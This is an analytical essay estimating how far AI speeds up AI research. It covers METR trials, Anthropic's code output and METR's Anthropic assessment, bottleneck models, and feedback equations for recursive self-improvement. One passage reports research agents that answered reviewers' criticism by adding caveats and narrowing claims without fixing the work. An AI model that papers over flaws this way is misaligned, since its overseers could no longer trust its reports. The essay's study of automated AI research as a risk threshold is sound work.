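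AI may also help less with the code that matters most. Kwa assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If AI sped up work on low-stakes code by a factor of 27, for example, it would speed up work on high-stakes code by only a factor of three. Under this assumption, eight times as much code gives an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66. Correcting for verbosity as well lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

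Kwa replies that verbosity can't explain most of the growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and eight times in the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and later models don't seem much wordier to Kwa. This is a good argument that verbosity accounts for a factor of two at most, but a factor of two is enough to bring uplift down to the disputed range.

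Code that nobody needed is harder to correct for. People at METR have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. These are Cadillac tasks, and counting lines of code gives them full weight. Kwa reasons that such code must be worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code, because people choose to spend time on it and AI rarely makes them more than 25 times as fast, but this lower bound is too low to rule out much.

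Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's programming trials, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI is 1.5 times as verbose and half of the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would then be 1.58, close to the 1.55 that Redwood Research guessed by other means and below Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5.

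The disagreement is therefore about the value of the code and has little to do with the choice of production function. Anthropic could test this directly by taking samples of old and new code, removing everything the code doesn't need to function, and asking researchers which of the remaining changes they would have spent their own time making.

AI may also speed up the other half of the job. If it made that half 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's 2.83 would rise to 3.22. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, and Amdahl's law gives a reason to agree. If these people used to spend half their time coding and still do the same mix of work, a fourfold gain requires AI to have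 at least doubled their speed at everything else, even if coding now takes no time.

### Adding computing power

A laboratory full of faster researchers still has the same number of chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes a rough Cobb-Douglas formula for the laboratory as a whole:

research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

The exponents add up to one because Greenblatt assumes that a company with researchers four times as fast and four times the computing power for experiments would do research four times as fast. If the researchers speed up but computing power stays the same, the second term is one, so an uplift of four gives a research speedup of 2.14.

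The exponents are based on judgment rather than estimated from data. Greenblatt finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and also 0.3 and 0.7, and trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. The formula also leaves out the tendency of ideas to become harder to find, which affects how progress continues but not its speed at a given moment.

The uplift in this formula is serial, so an uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as if everyone worked twice as fast. Doubling the number of people would help much less, because colleagues have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. An agent that does a second project while its user works on the first is more like an extra colleague than a faster one, so survey answers about the amount of work done can overstate serial uplift.

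Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't enlarge. On that split, a research speedup of 2.14 would raise the overall pace of AI progress by a factor of only 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.76. Kwa and Greenblatt disagree about the uplift needed to double the pace because Kwa's figure of 3.5 is for doubling the pace of research, while Greenblatt's 5.3 is for doubling the pace of all AI progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs.

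Anthropic has assumed a much weaker link. In the document that reported the fourfold productivity gain, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times what it observed. If that uplift is serial, the labor exponent would have to be between 0.19 and 0.25, depending on whether training runs count. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this and suggests that the survey may not have measured any well-defined kind of uplift.

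AI agents also use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the computing power that runs AI models as a possible bottleneck, alongside experiments, training, data and human labor. If a company moved a fifth of its chips from experiments to running agents, a research speedup of 1.77 would fall to 1.60 under Greenblatt's formula.

### One chain with two starting points

Suppose, contrary to the evidence in earlier sections, that the time ratio of 0.82 from METR's late-2025 trial applies unchanged to coding at an AI company. Coding is then 1.22 times as fast. If coding makes up half of the work, researcher uplift is √1.22, or 1.10, and the research speedup is 1.10^0.55, or 1.06.

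| Step | Starting from METR's trial | Starting from Anthropic's code output |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Time ratio of 0.82 | 8 times as much code per person |
| Researcher uplift | 1.10 | 2.83 |
| Research speedup | 1.06 | 1.77 |
| Pace of AI progress, including larger training runs | 1.04 | 1.51 |

The trial's confidence interval, from 38% less time to 9% more, becomes a range of 0.98 to 1.14 for the research speedup. This range is narrow only because each step shrinks the effect and its uncertainty together. It doesn't include uncertainty about the exponents, the share of coding or whether the trial's result applies in a different setting. With Greenblatt's alternative exponents, the research speedup is between 1.03 and 1.07 based on the trial, and between 1.37 and 2.07 based on the code figure.

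A forecaster who started from the trial would conclude that AI barely affects the pace of research, while one who started from the code output would conclude that AI has raised that pace by three quarters. Much of the gap exists because the two measurements come from different dates. In the last quarter of 2025, when METR's second trial was under way, Anthropic's code output per person was only 2.5 times its old level, which gives an uplift of 1.58. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of the gap between 1.10 and 2.83 arose after that quarter.

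The kind of measurement probably explains much of the remaining difference. The trial timed tasks that developers had already chosen, so wordier code could not make AI look better. Dividing the 2.5 by Kwa's verbosity factor of 1.83 gives 1.37 times as much real code, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.17. The trial's interval corresponds to uplifts from 0.96 to 1.27, which includes 1.17, so the two sources are compatible for late 2025.

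Differences in people and tools could explain the rest. The trial lost the developers who relied on AI most, whereas Anthropic's staff use agents every day and, in Kwa's judgment, probably had access to unreleased models. No trial comparing work with and without AI covers the period since the end of 2025, when the growth in code that needs explaining occurred. However, METR's November pilot shows that newer models can make people much faster at one engineering task.

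### How low the ceilings are

The chain assumes that faster coding always helps, though by less and less, while in other models the benefit has a ceiling. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones treats research as a large set of tasks that people or machines can do. Progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Jones measures how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest with a parameter that works like ρ in the CES formula. He prefers a value of about −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

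In Jones's main example, a third of research spending goes to machines and other things besides labor. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they now do, and the laboratory shifted its budget accordingly, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of the machines' tasks, because the others involve things like microscopes and buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

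The maximum speedup rises much further if AI takes over more of the human tasks. Infinitely good AI that also did a quarter of what researchers now do could make progress up to four times as fast, and if it did 90%, the limit would be 225 times. A tenfold acceleration requires machines to do about half of the human tasks, however well they do the tasks they already have. A trial that keeps testing the same kind of coding task would not detect AI taking over more tasks, even if the measured speedups kept growing.

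The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a ρ near −1 in the median field. The study used differences between people on a team, not between machines. Jones also gives an example from economics. Computers can now do in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, but understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast.

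AI research may have weaker bottlenecks than the median field. Jones notes that superintelligent AI could enormously speed up work that is nearly all thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, but would help much less where experiments dominate. AI research falls in between, since its experiments are software but need scarce chips. An elasticity of 0.5 is also the lowest value that Kwa considers compatible with Anthropic's code output. At that value, the researchers in Kwa's model could get an uplift of at most four from coding alone.

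Anthropic has already met one bottleneck of this kind. Its staff can't review code as fast as AI now produces it, which Anthropic describes as an instance of Amdahl's law. The staff also have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### Whether limited computing power caps the gain

People who do AI research expect chips to be the main constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that each member of staff was replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. They guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast.

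Greenblatt's exponents give a research speedup of about 42 times if one counts the change as 900 times as much labor, and 6.5 times if one counts only the thirtyfold gain in thinking speed. The interviewees' guesses are mostly near the lower end of this range or below it, as one would expect if chips become a tighter constraint as labor grows. But the guesses are weak evidence for any particular number, because they come from five people whom the interviewers reached through their own networks in March 2024.

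One of them reasoned that a shortage of computing power was already delaying experiments, so more labor would not help enormously. Several thought that better-designed experiments could get more out of the same chips, for example by avoiding subtle mistakes or stopping early when a result was clear. Small experiments would gain most, because coding time often limits them. But some methods work only in large models, and a laboratory that tested everything on small ones would miss them.

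Epoch AI has made a more formal version of the objection. Economists have estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If the same value held for researchers and computing power, even unlimited research labor could speed up progress only about sixfold with the supply of chips fixed.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes the use of that estimate. Manufacturing data cover roughly twofold, not thousandfold, changes in the ratio of labor to capital, and they show the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so laboratories could run fewer and fewer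 experiments close to that size. Progress in algorithms has not slowed, which weakens the objection that only such large experiments count. Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

The size of the gain determines how much this dispute matters. The next table uses the CES formula, holds computing power fixed, and weights labor and computing power equally, as Forethought does.

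| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Research speedup if uplift is 2.83 | If uplift is 30 | If labor is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.48 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.59 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.64 | 4.1 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.68 | 5.5 | No limit |

At an uplift of 2.83, the skeptics' and their critics' estimates of the research speedup differ by about as much as a small change in the weights would produce. The two sides disagree much more about what would happen if AI replaced researchers altogether. A forecaster estimating the present speedup can mostly ignore the dispute, unless the elasticity is close to zero.

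*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted two models to data from AI companies. Labor and computing power were strong substitutes in the baseline model but almost perfect complements in the alternative, which allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. Under the second result, faster researchers wouldn't speed up research at all without more chips, and both chains would end at a research speedup of one. The data on computing power and wages were limited, and Forethought's point about the past decade counts against the second model. But two reasonable models of the same companies' history gave opposite answers, so 0.55 and 0.45 shouldn't be treated as measured quantities.

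### Engineering without judgment

Both versions of the chain assume that AI speeds up coding and nothing else. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how far agents could go beyond coding. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to a leading AI conference but not yet made them public. They then gave the central question of each paper to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, a $3,000 budget for the model, and additional credits for chips. The two groups graded the agent's work. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

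The agents handled the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. Humans only helped with logistical problems, extended a deadline and asked for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped them after weak tests on small datasets.

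One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, but Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways.

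Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with stronger models, including Fable 5. Older evidence points the same way. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks under short time limits and worse under long ones. Reviewers also rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of researchers, but the advantage disappeared once experts had carried out both sets of ideas.

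Anthropic's data suggest that models' judgment is improving but still uneven. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Such a model could help a researcher who is stuck, but a researcher who always took its advice would give up many good decisions.

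How much this limits a laboratory depends on how much of its progress requires such judgment. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI does well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much is improving a known score. If Anthropic is right, agents that would fail a shadow evaluation could still take over a large part of its research.

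If it is wrong, the gains from faster coding will soon shrink. In Kwa's model with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers who code 23 times as fast already spend 83% of their time on other work. A further tenfold increase in their coding speed would raise their uplift from 2.75 to about 3.5, while doubling their speed at everything else would raise it to about 4.8.

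## What direct measurement inside AI companies found

The estimates so far start with individual tasks and work up to overall progress. A forecaster can instead measure how fast a company's models are improving, compare that with an earlier period, and ask how much of the change AI caused. This top-down approach avoids most of the steps between individual tasks and overall progress. If AI makes researchers faster but their experiments then have to wait for chips, the measured pace of improvement already includes the delay. But a company changes in many ways over a year, and a forecaster can't tell from the trend alone which change was responsible.

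### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt of this kind is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, and summarized in detail in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

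Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

The doubling happened while AI was mainly assisting researchers rather than automating their work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

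### How benchmark scores become a rate

The part of the evidence that outsiders can best examine is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is a poor record of progress, because it can't distinguish between models that fail nearly all of its tasks or between models that solve nearly all of them. The index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. In outline, Epoch AI's method assumes that

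share of tasks solved = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The analyst finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together. A model that solves half the tasks has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. If a is 1, a score of 73% puts a model one unit above that level, 88% puts it two units above, and 95% three.

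Tiny differences in score near the top of a benchmark therefore have a large effect on C. Going from 97% to 98% raises C about as much as going from 50% to 60%, so a few faulty questions can noticeably change a strong model's C. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

The rate of progress is the slope of models' index scores plotted against their dates. For an unreleased model, METR could use the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. In METR's main analysis, the rate after October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In August, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* treated 1.5 index points as about a month of progress. If that was the recent rate, the earlier one was about 0.8 points a month.

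The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and, more importantly, the choice of scale. Adding 100 to every score or doubling them all doesn't change the ratio of two slopes, but stretching one end of the scale does. Suppose models gained 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. If a point at the top of the scale represents only three quarters as much real improvement as a point lower down, the acceleration is 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed and got accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't show which is right.

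A single jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose progress continued at its old rate all year, except that one unusually large model added an extra six months' worth of progress in the middle. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would be 1.75 times as steep as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that a jump at Mythos could explain the trend in Anthropic's public models alone. But the newer unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which is evidence against a single jump. According to Mowshowitz, including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

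### Other companies' models

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons for the difference. Scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, in which case part of the later rise is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Other AI companies can't serve as a control group for Anthropic either, because a control would have to work without AI assistance, and every leading AI company uses its own models. If a rival accelerated as much as Anthropic, AI could have helped both equally, or both could have adopted the same new training method.

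The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a serious rival explanation for the 1.9. In spring 2026, Epoch AI analyzed public data and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of its four measures. The best fit had separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's baseline period contains both kinds. Part of the 1.9 could therefore reflect the end of the slower, non-reasoning trend instead of faster research. Several other curves fitted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch's data don't establish this explanation.

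### Who gets the credit

METR, which had Anthropic's data on training compute, confidently ruled out faster growth in that compute as the source of the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute has grown throughout, but it could make the index's slope steeper only by growing faster than before. If the computing power used to train each new model quadrupled every year in both periods, it would raise the index by about the same amount each year.

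The remaining explanations include more staff, better ideas and AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. If the pace rose to 1.4, the estimate for all developers, AI alone would have raised it to 1.32.

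Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. Suppose AI makes research labor K times as productive and the company responds with K times the computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, research then speeds up by

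K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of this gain and chips for 45%. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Whether to credit AI with the extra chips depends on the question. If Anthropic lost its AI tools today but kept its chips, it would lose only the labor part of the gain. This is the relevant calculation for a regulator who wants to know what limits on experimental compute would achieve. A forecaster who wants to know how much improvements in AI have changed the pace of research needs to count both parts, because Anthropic would have had less reason to move chips into experiments if AI had never become useful. This assumes that Anthropic added the chips because of AI, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives.

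### The evidence that readers can't see

The redactions make the attribution especially hard to check. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. It also removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR cautions that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

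This rationale skews the public record, because the best evidence of a large acceleration is likely to be evidence of methods that work. METR's overall judgment of about 2 is slightly above its main public estimate of 1.9, so the hidden evidence evidently did not persuade most of the team that this figure was far too high. A reader who gives no weight to the hidden evidence has only the public analyses, whose estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9.

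METR disclosed other pressures on its work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

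Even if nothing were redacted, the measurement would cover only clearly specified tasks with gradable results. Models improve most easily at such tasks because developers can train on them. The agents that failed the shadow evaluations were good engineers but had poor research judgment, and an index of well-specified tasks could grow twice as fast without that judgment improving.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

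The factor of two matters because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses it in the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

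METR's estimate doesn't match this definition exactly. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which could be higher or lower than the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The threshold also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. It is also unclear whether AI has to cause the whole doubling. If it does, an acceleration of 1.9 with 80% of the increase due to AI falls short. If AI only has to be the main cause, the data can't show whether the threshold was met, because the measured interval extends well past two.

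In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reached a more cautious public conclusion, that AI had produced a significant speedup but not yet a twofold one. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

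The public statement was compatible with the private estimate, but an outsider could reasonably have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. Anthropic kept rating the risk "low". A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), said Anthropic held that rating with noticeably less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR, in its review of the report's section on automated research, agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold in July. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

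### Cotra and Mowshowitz on the doubling

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra concludes from the public text that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and then works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster researchers must have become.

AI capabilities depend on algorithms and training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to more than double in speed for overall progress to double. Cotra suggests a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it. Algorithmic progress depends on labor and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power doesn't speed up, the gain in labor has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about 4 to 9.

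Cotra adds an effect that Greenblatt's formula leaves out. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips roughly made up for this. When the pace of progress doubles, ideas get harder to find twice as fast, but the company doesn't hire twice as fast, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary uplift is around 10.

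In informal Slack polls, where Anthropic's staff voted with emoji, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's figure of 10. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's figure depends on several assumptions. If the staff's serial uplift were 12, Greenblatt's formula would predict progress about 2.9 times as fast, at the top of METR's range. Either the staff overestimated, as METR's developers did in early 2025, or ideas have already become harder to find, or chips limit research more than the formula assumes.

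Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, but he was surprised that others were. Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected much either. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in its Opus 5.5 system card. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who greatly revised their views in November had made a mistake earlier.

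Greenblatt's expectation was consistent with the rest of the sceptical case. Redwood Research had guessed that AI was worth as much as staff working 1.55 times as fast, which Greenblatt's formula converts into an overall pace of 1.18. If METR's central estimate is correct, Redwood's guess was too low or went out of date within months. But 1.18 is within the range of METR's analyses, so someone who trusted only the public data could have kept the old view with less confidence.

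### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use AI than about how fast its models improve. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a post from September. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing power to run agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

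Kahn's article opens by restating the first figure as three days of "research output" for every human day. OpenAI's word was "effort", and its figure is compatible with very different amounts of output. If an agent's day of effort produced as much as a researcher's, total research labor would be 4.1 times what it was. With the same chips, Greenblatt's formula would then give a research speedup of at most 2.2, since extra workers help less than faster ones. If an agent's day produced a tenth as much as a researcher's, the speedup would be about 1.16.

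Spending is an even more indirect measure, because a researcher can spend $7,000 on agents that repeat one another's mistakes. The high 90th-percentile figure does show how unevenly people use the tools, which is a problem for any trial with a handful of participants.

The number of experiments researchers run can greatly exaggerate their progress. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. But researchers probably tried their best ideas first even when experiments took longer to implement. Suppose the best idea has a 50% chance of working, the second-best 25%, the third-best about 17%, and the nth-best 50%/n. Testing ten ideas instead of three then yields about 60% more successes on average, from more than three times as many experiments. A trial that timed a fixed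 list of tasks would miss these extra successes.

OpenAI's other figures suggest that the need for human intervention and planning still limits the work. In more than half of the cases where an agent succeeded after four to eight hours of work, a person had intervened at least once, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Like OpenAI's activity data, this share doesn't show whether research has sped up, because it could rise to 100% without Anthropic improving its models any faster.

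In their proposal for measuring the automation of AI research, Chan and colleagues recommend tracking such figures together because each is imperfect in a different way. Their metrics include researchers' use of time, headcount, the distribution of computing power, and capital's share of research spending. They include randomized trials comparing people and AI, along with benchmarks, among the leading indicators of what AI could automate. They think companies could also use such trials to see whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, but warn that trials take significantly more effort than benchmarks or staff surveys.

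A monthly record of the chips available for experiments, one of their easier metrics to collect, would improve METR's attribution. Researchers could use it to test Tadepalli's argument, which they can otherwise only debate by asking what a sensible company would have done.

### Where the two approaches meet

The next table converts each estimate into the same two quantities, using Greenblatt's formula and his split between algorithms and training runs. For the estimates based on the index, it includes only the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI.

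| Evidence | Period | Pace of AI progress due to AI | Corresponding researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's programming trial | Late 2025 | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| Greenblatt's expectation | 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Anthropic's code output, from Kwa | Second quarter of 2026 | 1.51 | 2.8 |
| Index, all developers | Year to October 2026 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| Index, Anthropic only | Year to October 2026 | 1.72 | 3.8 |
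| Index, full range of METR's analyses | Year to October 2026 | 1.08 to 2.52 | 1.2 to 8.7 |

The estimate from code output falls between the two main estimates from the index. The dates also match fairly well, since the index covers a year centered on April 2026. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods are prone to different errors. Wordy code would inflate Kwa's figure but not the index, which could instead be skewed by a distorted benchmark scale. However, both rely on data that Anthropic collected about itself.

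The comparison is rough in other ways. Kwa's figure is relative to research without AI, while the index is relative to a period when AI already helped a little, so the index should give a slightly lower number for the same effect. Applying the 80% to the whole year has the opposite effect, because METR thinks AI's share was smaller at the start. With Greenblatt's alternative exponents, the code figure gives values from 1.25 to 1.71. Both approaches indicate that AI has substantially sped up progress at Anthropic, but they don't establish whether the speedup is closer to a quarter or three quarters.

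### Whether the trials were wrong

The trial is the outlier in the table, and its bias can explain only part of the gap. METR called the result a likely lower bound because developers withheld tasks and the heaviest AI users did not take part. But if AI sped up only coding, and coding made up half of the work, an uplift of 3.8 would require coding to be about 14 times as fast, or to take 93% less time. The trial's interval extends only to 38% less time. Even if developers had withheld 30% of their tasks and AI would have saved 90% of the time on those, the trial's central estimate of time saved would rise only from 18% to 56%, averaging the logarithms of the time ratios.

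The trial's age explains more. It began in August 2025 and METR reported it the following February, so it measured AI's effect at the start of the period that the index covers. METR's assessment is consistent with the trial for those months, because it gives causes other than AI a large role in late 2025. In February, the trial was still a roughly accurate description of that winter, but by October it was several generations of models out of date. In METR's November pilot, the step from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 alone made a 1.8-fold difference on one engineering task.

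The trial also measured something different, the time people took on work they had already planned. Much of the gain that Anthropic's researchers describe comes from experiments they would otherwise have skipped, which a time ratio on tasks chosen in advance doesn't count. A new trial of the same design with current models would bring the results up to date but still leave out those experiments.

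### What a trend can't supply

The index can show that progress became faster, but METR had to judge the cause from interviews and internal records and by ruling out other explanations, and its 80% is an informed guess. A company could test the cause directly by giving each new model to a random half of its research teams first. Both halves would have the same training methods, management and rate of hiring, so a difference in their progress beyond what chance would produce could only come from the model, or from the extra chips and attention that teams with the model managed to get. The company could separate these effects by fixing each team's share of chips in some of the comparisons.

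Such a trial would measure the effect on teams, while the index measures the effect on the company. Together they would also test the link between the two, which forecasters now estimate by judgment. Suppose a series of trials found that the past year's models had raised researcher uplift by a factor of 3.8. With AI raising the overall pace to 1.72, the exponent on labor would be 0.55, as Greenblatt assumed. If the trials found a factor of 10 instead, the exponent would have to be about 0.32, and chips would be a much tighter constraint. If they found a factor of only 1.5, AI could not have caused most of the acceleration under any exponent below one, and METR's 80% figure would be wrong.

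## From today's multiplier to a forecast

METR's central figures for Anthropic imply that AI has raised the company's pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level. A forecast for the next year also depends on how that multiplier will change as models improve, and whether better AI can make up for easy discoveries running out sooner as research speeds up. Growth models of research combine both effects in one equation.

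### The feedback equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, L the amount of research labor including AI's contribution, and E the computing power for experiments. A common form of the equation is

growth rate of A = c × (L^α × E^(1 − α))^λ ÷ A^β

where c is a constant. The exponent α says how much labor matters compared with chips, and is 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula. λ is at most one, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

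Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the company run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles. The numerator then grows by a factor of 2^(αλ) and the denominator by 2^β. Whether research speeds up or slows down depends on the returns parameter,

r = αλ ÷ β

If r is above one, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is below one, each doubling takes longer, because ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of AI researchers grows.

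For example, suppose αλ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings, which make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, take 64 months if r is 0.7, 30 months if r is 1, and 18 months if r is 1.6. With r at 1.6, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 25 months. That can't happen, so some limit the equation leaves out would have to end the acceleration. Estimates of r are very uncertain. Epoch AI has estimated r with four methods, and 1.6 is well within the margins of error of three of them.

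### When AI only assists

While people still do part of the research, doubling A need not double L. Suppose instead that it multiplies L by 2^u. The feedback then accelerates without limit only if u × r is at least one. If u × r is smaller and the company keeps adding staff and chips at its old rates, algorithmic progress settles at a new steady pace:

new pace = old pace ÷ (1 − u × r)

If u × r is 0.5, the pace doubles and stays there. If it is 0.75, the pace quadruples. A company whose algorithms are improving twice as fast as before could be at the start of an explosion or already close to its new steady pace, and a single measurement of the pace isn't enough to determine which.

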